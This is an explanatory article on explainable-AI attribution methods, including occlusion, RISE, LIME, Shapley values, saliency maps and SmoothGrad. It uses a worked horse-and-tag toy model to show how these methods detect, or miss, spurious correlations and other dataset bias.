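# Explainable AI: methods for interpreting neural network outputs and detecting dataset bias

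## What explainable AI explains, and what dataset bias is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a trained model produced an output. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. One common use of explanations is that they can show when a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. For example, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that networks that diagnose pneumonia or dementia have relied on hospital identifiers or image quality.

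The first AI systems hardly needed explainability research. MYCIN, an early 1970s program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. The field stayed fairly small until deep networks, which have many layers of computation, spread into practical use. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications in the Scopus database and dated the broad rise of interest to 2017.

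The methods themselves are about as young. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list 29 of them in a summary table, and 23 date from 2015 or later. DARPA, the American defence research agency, helped drive their development through a programme called XAI, which sought techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. European data-protection law added a legal motive.

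### A classifier as a function

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as pictures with a horse and pictures without one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a mathematical function f that takes a list of input features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a class score. The features are numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or a patient's blood values. The score is also a number, and it is the model's measure of the evidence for a class before it makes a decision. If there is only one class to accept or reject, the model decides by comparing the score with a threshold. If there are several, each class has its own score and the model picks the highest. Most explanations account for the score rather than the decision.

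A neural network computes the score in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. A layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small sum. It multiplies each incoming number a_j by a weight w_jk, adds up the products and a constant b_k, and replaces a negative total with zero:

a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

The result a_k is the neuron's activation, and the operation max(0, ·) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The constant is usually called the "bias", which is unrelated to dataset bias. If a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1 and has no constant, weights of 1 and −1 give a total of 1, and the neuron outputs 1. Weights of 1 and −3 give a total of −1, and it outputs 0. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the errors on those examples.

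The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Explanation methods use the same calculus on the inputs that training uses on the weights.

Das and Rad define a white-box model as one whose architecture and weights are known, and a black-box model as one where they are hidden from the user. They point out that a white-box model is not necessarily explainable. Its owner can look up every weight and still not know why it classified a picture as a horse. A standard image network such as VGG-16 takes in 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel means little on its own.

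An attribution explains a neural network's output by recording how much each input feature contributed to it. Samek and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. For one sample that the network predicted to be weak, they calculated a signed number for each feature. Low cement content and below-average age lowered the predicted strength, while a large quantity of blast-furnace slag partly offset the reduction. An attribution drawn over an image, text or signal is called a heatmap.

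A feature's contribution here is always measured against a reference. In the example, a feature gets a large number only if its value differs from a reference value and the output responds to that difference. The baseline is the reference input that represents the absence of features. For images, it is often a plain black picture, which causes a problem when the black parts of a picture matter, because they don't differ from the baseline.

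### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output. A doctor who must act on a model's classification of one patient needs this kind. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. One method searches for the input that gives a class its highest possible score, which serves as a prototype of the class as the model represents it. Samek and colleagues point out that a prototype is of little help with a borderline case, where the user needs to know which features raised the score for the class and which lowered it.

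A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is instead built so that a person can read the computation itself. Post-hoc methods don't change the model or its accuracy, but their explanations can be wrong. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that such an explanation may not reflect the true basis of the prediction. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes, and most disputes in this field are about it.

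"Interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, the steps a model takes to make its workings clear. They also tie explainability to an audience, since an explanation that is clear to an engineer may be useless to a patient. Mumuni and Mumuni review attempts to distinguish the two terms, then use them interchangeably, as most people do.

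### Two surveys from 2020

Das and Rad set out to cover the published research on explaining deep networks from 2007 to 2020, which they gathered by keyword from Google Scholar and other databases, and to restate the main algorithms in one notation. They sort methods along three axes:

- Scope: local or global.
- Methodology: perturbation, which changes the input and watches the output, or backpropagation, which sends a signal backwards through the network from the output to the input.
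- Usage: intrinsic, where the explanation is part of the model's design, or post-hoc.

The scheme is useful, but it doesn't sort the methods cleanly. Ten of the 29 methods in their summary table fit neither kind of methodology and are labelled "other". The table also lists every post-hoc method as model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model. This is true of methods that only need to run the model on changed inputs, but not of relevance propagation, which needs access to the network's layers and a rule for each type of layer.

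Samek and colleagues have a narrower focus, post-hoc methods that attribute a score to input features. They don't aim to be encyclopedic, and they acknowledge a "slightly biased point of view" that draws on their own work. They describe four families of methods. A local surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a weighted sum, that imitates the network near one input. Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the score falls. Gradient-based methods use the slopes of the score, usually averaged over many inputs because a single gradient is noisy. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share. On Das and Rad's methodology axis, surrogates and occlusion count as perturbation methods, while gradient-based methods and relevance propagation count as backpropagation methods.

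Samek, Montavon and their co-author Klaus-Robert Müller helped invent relevance propagation, one of the three methods they compare, so their declared bias matters when reading their results.

Both surveys have gaps that reflect their age and focus. Das and Rad compare eight methods by eye on four photographs, and they acknowledge that evaluation in the field is immature. They label 22 of the 29 methods in their table "image". Samek and colleagues discuss interpretable models only briefly. Neither survey has a section on large language models, the text-writing systems that now dominate AI, whereas Mumuni and Mumuni have one section on explaining these models and another on using them to explain other models. Both surveys present finding bias as a main benefit of XAI, but neither clarifies what "bias" in a dataset might mean.

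### Three senses of dataset bias

Das and Rad define bias as a model's "disproportionate weight, prejudice, favor, or inclination" towards subsets of data. This definition covers at least three kinds of dataset fault, which need different repairs.

One form of dataset bias is the spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task. The standard example is a collection of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. A network can do well on this dataset by classifying the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates two origins of such correlations. The link between water birds and water is world-induced, since it exists in nature. If only the water-bird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that link would be sampling-induced,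 since it would come from how the data was collected. Whether either kind of link is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use. So no statistic computed from the dataset alone can settle which correlations are spurious. Someone who knows the task has to judge the features the model uses, and explanations can help reveal those features.

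The spuriously correlated feature, here the water or the signature, is called the confounder. In statistics, the word has the stricter meaning of a common cause of two other variables, but most machine-learning research uses it in the looser sense.

A dataset can also be unrepresentative, with too few examples of some of the people or things the model will be used on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Careful random sampling does not always fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population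 will make up about 5% of a perfect sample, which may be too little for the model to learn from.

Datasets can also record human prejudice. Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why this problem needs its own name. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap narrows. In the second, her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and underrates women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice. Sometimes the data are accurate and the problem is in the world they describe. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure is not a question about sampling.

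The three faults overlap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that an unrepresentative sample can create spurious correlations between people's sensitive characteristics and other features. Explanation methods are most useful for detecting spurious correlations. An attribution can highlight a signature in the corner of a picture, but it can't show that the wedding pictures from Pakistan are missing from the dataset. A model that reproduces unfair ratings may also rely on features that look sensible, so an attribution may not reveal the problem.

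### The horse that could not count, and the horse-and-tag model

Models that get the right answers from a confounder are said to follow a Clever Hans strategy, named after a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions and found that he got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number.

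Networks do the same because training rewards only fewer errors on the examples. The labels "water bird" and "land bird" don't specify which features distinguish the two. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy, the network may well rely on the background instead.

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows the problem in full. Let h be 1 if a picture contains a horse and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if it carries a copyright tag and 0 if not. The class score for "horse" is

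score = min(1, h + t)

This formula equals 1 − max(0, 1 − h − t), so it is a neural network with one ReLU neuron and one output. It is a simplified analogue of a real classifier that relied on copyright tags in horse photographs.

| Horse (h) | Tag (t) | Score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model fails only on tagged pictures without a horse, and this failure barely shows up in ordinary testing. Developers usually measure accuracy on a part of the dataset they set aside before training, so the test pictures share the training pictures' flaws. Suppose the test set has 100 horse pictures, all tagged, and 100 others, of which 4 are tagged. The model gets 196 of 200 right, or 98%. The four it gets wrong are the minority group, the pictures that break the usual pattern. Without such pictures in the test set, its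 accuracy would be 100%. In an archive where every picture is tagged and half show horses, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

An explanation could reveal the fault earlier, from a single picture that the model gets right. When h = t = 1, the score is 1, and either feature alone would have produced it. An attribution method has to divide that 1 between the horse and the tag, and if it gives the tag nothing, the explanation won't reveal the fault.

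## Removing parts of the input: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature and see whether the score changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that do this in some form, and traced the idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two situations that differ in one respect. Each method is defined by how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns many removals into one number per feature. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values usually all measure the class score. They differ in the other two, and they disagree even on the horse-and-tag model with h = t = 1.

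### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the network's output at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active group of neurons in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel, so looking only at which neurons were active would have identified the wrong part.

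This method is occlusion. As a formula, the attribution of feature i is

R_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here "x without i" is the input with feature i, often a whole patch of pixels, replaced by a neutral value. Samek and colleagues used patches of 32 × 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 picture that makes 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and the network must run once for each. Removing pixels one at a time would take 50,176 runs. Larger patches need fewer runs but give a coarser heatmap. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model whose owner offers it through a website but keeps its internals secret.

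If the score is a sum of separate contributions, occlusion recovers each contribution exactly. It fails when features can substitute for each other. In the horse-and-tag model at h = t = 1, hiding the horse leaves a score of min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the horse gets 1 − 1 = 0. The tag gets 0 for the same reason. The heatmap is blank, although the score is 1 and depends only on these two features. Hiding both at once would reduce the score to 0, but occlusion hides only one feature at a time. If the score were 1 only when both features were present, occlusion would produce the opposite error, giving each feature 1 for a total of 2.

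The blank heatmap is the more dangerous error for someone looking for dataset bias. A confounder usually appears together with the object. If the model can use either one, occlusion misses the confounder in pictures that contain both, which make up most of the dataset.

### Random masks and optimised masks

One remedy is to hide many regions together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this at random. They define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

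S_i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

The mask m holds a number for each pixel, 1 to keep it and 0 to hide it, and ⊙ multiplies the picture and mask pixel by pixel. To make a mask, the method switches each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture, and crops it at a random offset. The experiments used 4,000 masks per picture for the network VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids speckled masks, because scattered changes to single pixels can shift a network's score for no sensible reason. The heatmaps are still sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

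In one example from Petsiuk and his co-authors, ResNet-50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

In the horse-and-tag model, every mask that keeps the horse scores 1, as does every mask that keeps the tag, so S = 1 for both. An irrelevant patch of sky still gets 0.75, because three of the four combinations of horse and tag score 1. A RISE value therefore means little without the average score over all masks for comparison, which is also 0.75. The horse and the tag are both 0.25 above that average, so RISE finds the tag that occlusion missed.

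Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single best mask. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the score by hiding as little as possible:

minimise λ · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f(x hidden according to m)

The number λ sets the penalty for hiding each pixel, usually by blurring it. The search takes about 300 gradient steps, so unlike occlusion and RISE, it needs access to the network's gradients. In the preservation game, the goal is instead to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

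These two games give different answers for the horse-and-tag model. In the deletion game, deleting both features adds a penalty of 2λ and lowers the score to 0, while deleting neither adds no penalty and leaves the score at 1. So if λ is below 0.5, the best mask deletes both, which reveals that the model uses the tag. In the preservation game, keeping either feature is enough. The formula doesn't favour the tag over the horse, so the game may well return a mask that shows a horse and no tag, which would hide the model's reliance on the tag.

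The deletion game turned up a case of dataset bias. For a picture that the network GoogLeNet classified as "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar did. When they looked through some of the ImageNet pictures labelled "chocolate sauce", spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

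### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It builds a local surrogate, a readable stand-in for the model near one input, in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for pictures they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
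2. Make variants of the input by switching off random selections of parts, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variant z a weight for its closeness to the original input x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a weighted sum g to the model's scores by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of parts that are on or off. The user limits how many parts may have a weight other than zero.

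The weights of the fitted sum are the explanation. With 5,000 variants, explaining a random forest (here, a model that averages 1,000 decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining the image network Inception took about ten minutes in 2016.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Because the held-out posts came from the same collection, the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

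In step 3, the listing of LIME in Das and Rad's survey computes the distance from the difference between the model's predictions, whereas the original uses the difference between the inputs. The listing therefore gives the least weight to the variants whose scores changed most, which are the ones that show what the model depends on.

With only two parts, there is no need to sample. The four possible inputs have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the 0 belongs to the picture with neither horse nor tag. With equal weights and a constant term, the best fit is

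g = 0.25 + 0.5h + 0.5t

so the horse and the tag get 0.5 each. The fit isn't perfect even at the input it is meant to explain, where it gives 1.25 and the true score is 1.

The result changes if inputs closer to the original get more weight. If the squared distance is the number of parts switched off, an input with one part off has weight q = exp(−1/σ²) and an input with both off has weight q². The fit then gives each feature q/(1 + q), which is 0.27 for σ = 1, 0.02 for σ = 0.5, and approaches 0 as σ shrinks. In the limit, LIME uses only inputs with one part missing, which makes it the same as occlusion. The choice of σ alone therefore determines whether the explanation shows the tag, and the model provides no basis for that choice.

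Random sampling adds to the problem, since two runs of LIME draw different variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in the fitted weights and warned users not to overlook them. Many later studies have tried to make the sampling more stable. Das and Rad describe a version of LIME that replaces the random variants with a cluster of training examples close to the input.

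Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it. The chosen parts may also be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", switching patches on and off can't show that the sepia tone is the reason.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. To explain a model, one treats the features as the players and the score as the winnings. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. Let the features join one at a time, note how much each one changes the score when it joins, and average over every possible order:

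φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all features, M is their number and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the horse-and-tag model, the two features can be added in either order. Whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each contributes 0.5 on average.

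Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score with all features minus the score with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, its values are the sums of their values.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.

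For the horse and the tag, the first two are enough. Symmetry makes the values equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this result. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a score as a constant plus one number per feature. They also showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the sum equals the score exactly, missing features get zero, and the values are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's value does not fall.

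Some popular methods violate consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees. Tree A gives a risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Tree B is the same but adds 10 whenever there is a cough. An older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each check with the change in average risk. If the four combinations are equally common, a patient with both symptoms gets 40 for the cough from tree A and only 25 from tree B, although tree B relies on the cough more. This happens because the cough is the first check in tree B but the second in tree A. The Shapley value of the cough doesn't depend on the order of the checks, and it rises from 30 in tree A to 35 in tree B.

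### What the exact values cost

The formula sums over every subset of the features, and M features have 2^M subsets. If the features are the 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid over a picture, there are about 563 trillion subsets.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a LIME-style fit. It replaces LIME's closeness weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

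where |z′| is the number of parts left on and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many parts. Inputs with nearly everything on, or nearly everything off, weigh most. The full and the empty input have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly. In the horse-and-tag model this forces the constant to be 0 and the two weights to add up to 1, which removes the error of 0.25 in LIME's fit and leaves 0.5 each. No σ remains for the user to choose. A fit to all variants takes on the order of 2^M + M³ steps, though, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample, and its output is an estimate.

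TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values quickly for decision trees. It passes down each tree once and tracks what share of the feature subsets of each size would reach each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, and M features, this cuts the running time from roughly TL2^M to TLD². A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the factor D² to D without using more memory.

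Neural networks have no general shortcut of this kind. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them backwards through the layers, but the result for the whole network is only an approximation.

More recent theory has made clearer what these methods share. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, write occlusion, RISE and Shapley values as one formula:

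a_i = Σ_S w_S · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

Each method is defined by its weights w_S and by F, the score that remains when only some features are present. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set of all other features, while Shapley values spread it over every subset of them. The axioms justify Shapley's weights, but not any particular choice of F.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Most models can't run with a gap in the input, so something has to fill it. There are three main choices:

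- A fixed value: zero, grey or the average of the dataset. Occlusion and RISE do this, and so does LIME on pictures.
- An independent draw: take the removed features from other examples at random, ignoring the features that stay, and average the scores. KernelSHAP does this. Other names for it are "marginal" and "interventional".
- A conditional draw: use only values that occur together with the features that stay, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Another name is "observational".

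Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional draws. They then replace these with independent draws, assuming the features are independent, or with a fixed average, assuming the model is also linear. When features are correlated, the independence assumption fails and the choice of draw changes the SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even TreeSHAP has a version for each kind of draw, and that the two disagree whenever features are correlated.

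The difference can be large, as in the test set from the horse-and-tag example, where all 100 horse pictures and 4 of the 100 others have tags. The table gives Shapley values for a tagged horse picture under three models.

| Model | Independent: horse | Independent: tag | Conditional: horse | Conditional: tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the tag (score = t) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reads only the horse (score = h) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
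| Reads either (score = min(1, h + t)) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The explanation separates the three models when the draws are independent. Conditional draws make a model that looks only at the tag almost indistinguishable from one that looks only at the horse, because each feature predicts the other in this dataset. A search for spurious correlations depends on telling those two models apart. The values in the last row are smaller than the earlier 0.5 because the average score in this dataset is 0.52, which leaves only 0.48 to divide.

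### The dispute over Shapley values

Most of the published objections to Shapley values as explanations concern the choice between conditional and independent draws. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) set out the positions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Janzing and colleagues, and separately Sundararajan and Najmi, objected that conditional draws can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a stricter dummy axiom to rule this out. Frye and colleagues objected that independent draws produce impossible inputs, on which a model's score may mean nothing. Kumar and colleagues concluded that having two incompatible versions was a fundamental problem for Shapley values as attributions.

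Chen and his co-authors reply that the two versions serve different purposes. Independent draws are "true to the model" and conditional draws are "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with American health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then included body mass index (BMI) as a fifth feature when explaining it. BMI received no credit under independent draws, since the model doesn't use it. Conditional draws gave it some credit because it is correlated with the other features.

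In one of their two experiments, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the Shapley value of a feature under independent draws is its weight times its distance from the average, β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly the amount that setting the feature to its average subtracts from the output.

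The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes. But Chen and colleagues found that a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, gives much of the same improvement without conditional draws.

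Their argument is persuasive within its limits, and it favours independent draws for finding faults in a model. They say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. They see one use for conditional draws in detecting bias, to reveal that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, that its developers left out. They add that a simple check of correlations can also find the features that stand in for the missing one.

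Covert, Lundberg and Lee instead favour conditional draws. They argue that only these are consistent with the axioms of probability, and they show that such draws let one read an attribution as an amount of information. Lundberg and Lee also co-wrote *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, so the two positions don't belong to separate groups of researchers. Explaining what information a feature carries about the outcome requires conditional draws, but explaining how the model uses the feature does not.

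Conditional draws are also hard to make. With many features, few or no other examples have exactly the same values for the features being kept, so one needs a second model of how the features vary together, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation. Aas and colleagues tried several such models in an extension of KernelSHAP.

### Unnatural inputs and generated fillings

Fixed values and independent draws share the weakness that Frye and colleagues described. A photograph with a grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the picture is unusual rather than because something important is missing. The filling can also add evidence, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may lead a classifier to detect a balloon.

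Optimised masks are the most prone to artefacts, because the search favours any change that lowers the score. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the deletion game without precautions, one mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. To guard against this, they built the mask from a coarse grid, penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search. They also preferred blurring to a constant colour or noise, because it creates fewer sharp edges.

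A more ambitious remedy is to fill the gap using a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. It generates plausible content based on the surroundings, so the classifier receives what looks like a normal photograph. Samek and colleagues mention this as an improvement on grey patches because it avoids visual artefacts.

This remedy can hide dataset bias, because painting in what fits the surroundings is a form of conditional draw. For example, when a grey patch replaces the tag in a horse picture, the score of the model that reads only the tag falls from 1 to 0, and occlusion gives the tag the full 1. A generative model trained on the same dataset, where every horse picture has a tag, would probably paint a tag back in. The score would then stay at 1, and the tag would get 0. A generative model trained on a wider collection of pictures would be less likely to do this.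 It is safest to look at the filled-in pictures before trusting the heatmap.

### What one number per feature leaves out

Even when the method for filling in absent features is fixed, a Shapley value combines effects that one may want to separate. For example, if absent features are set to 0, the horse and the tag in a tagged horse picture each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both the horse-and-tag model and a model whose score is 0.5h + 0.5t. But erasing the tag halves the second model's score without changing the first's.

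Lundberg and colleagues address this with SHAP interaction values, which they base on an older index from game theory. For a pair of features i and j, the interaction value is

Φ_ij = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The last bracket measures how much the pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the two features' separate effects. Subtracting a feature's interactions from its Shapley value leaves its main effect.

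In the horse-and-tag model, the interaction value is ½ · (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −0.5, counted once for each feature. Each feature has a main effect of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The two main effects and two interaction values still add up to the score, 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The negative interaction suggests that the features duplicate each other. For the model 0.5h + 0.5t, the interaction is 0.

For tree models, computing the full set of interaction values takes about M times as much computation as the Shapley values, on the order of TMLD². For deep networks, Samek and colleagues consider exact values infeasible in most cases. A developer who already suspects a particular tag can check it with less computation by running the network four times: on the original picture, with the horse hidden, with the tag hidden and with both hidden.

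## Following the gradient: saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

Removal methods may run a network thousands of times to explain one output. The gradient is much cheaper, because a single backward pass gives the slope of the class score for every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into a heatmap known as a saliency map. For each pixel p, they took the largest absolute slope among its colour channels c:

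M_p = max_c |∂f/∂x_{p,c}|

The reasoning behind saliency maps starts from a linear model, f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but for very small changes to a given picture it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. The pixels with the steepest slopes need to change least to affect the score most.

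Simonyan and his co-authors expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required drawing a box around the object. With five guesses per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of test pictures, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This is a respectable result because their network had learned only from class labels, while the winner had also trained on boxes.

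### Sensitivity and contribution

A slope measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from the pixel's contribution, the part of the score that its current value accounts for. Suppose a score is 5a + b, and an input has a = 0 and b = 3. The score is more sensitive to a, but all of it comes from b. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives the right contributions here, 0 and 3. In simple ReLU networks, this variant, called gradient times input, gives the same result as the basic form of relevance propagation.

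The horse-and-tag model shows a worse problem. Let h and t take any value between 0 and 1, so that the score min(1, h + t) has a slope with respect to each. In a picture with neither horse nor tag, both slopes are 1, so the saliency map marks both features even though they are absent. In a tagged horse picture, the map marks neither feature, because the score stops rising once h + t reaches 1 and both slopes are 0. Multiplying the slopes by the input doesn't help with the tagged picture, since 0 × 1 is still 0.

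This failure is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is the horse-and-tag model with x = h + t. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its slope at x = 2 is 0. Occlusion also gave both the horse and the tag a score of 0, but only because each can substitute for the other. The gradient fails even with a single feature, because it measures only the effect of a tiny change.

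### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of deep networks also tend to have bright pixels scattered over the background. One explanation is that the slope changes erratically between similar inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take one number and return one number, and plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

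Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, so each extra layer halves it. Residual networks have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and with suitable rescaling their correlation falls only as 1/√L. They proved this for untrained networks with random weights, and they expect training to reduce the effect.

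Training doesn't remove it, though. Samek and colleagues fed a trained VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a picture by so little that the first and last versions looked identical. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel fluctuated strongly across them.

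Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) Σ_s ∂f/∂x_i (x + ε_s), with ε_s drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and his co-authors found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They compared maps for 200 random pictures by eye and judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, but a map that looks better may not be more faithful to the network. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would make the map less accurate.

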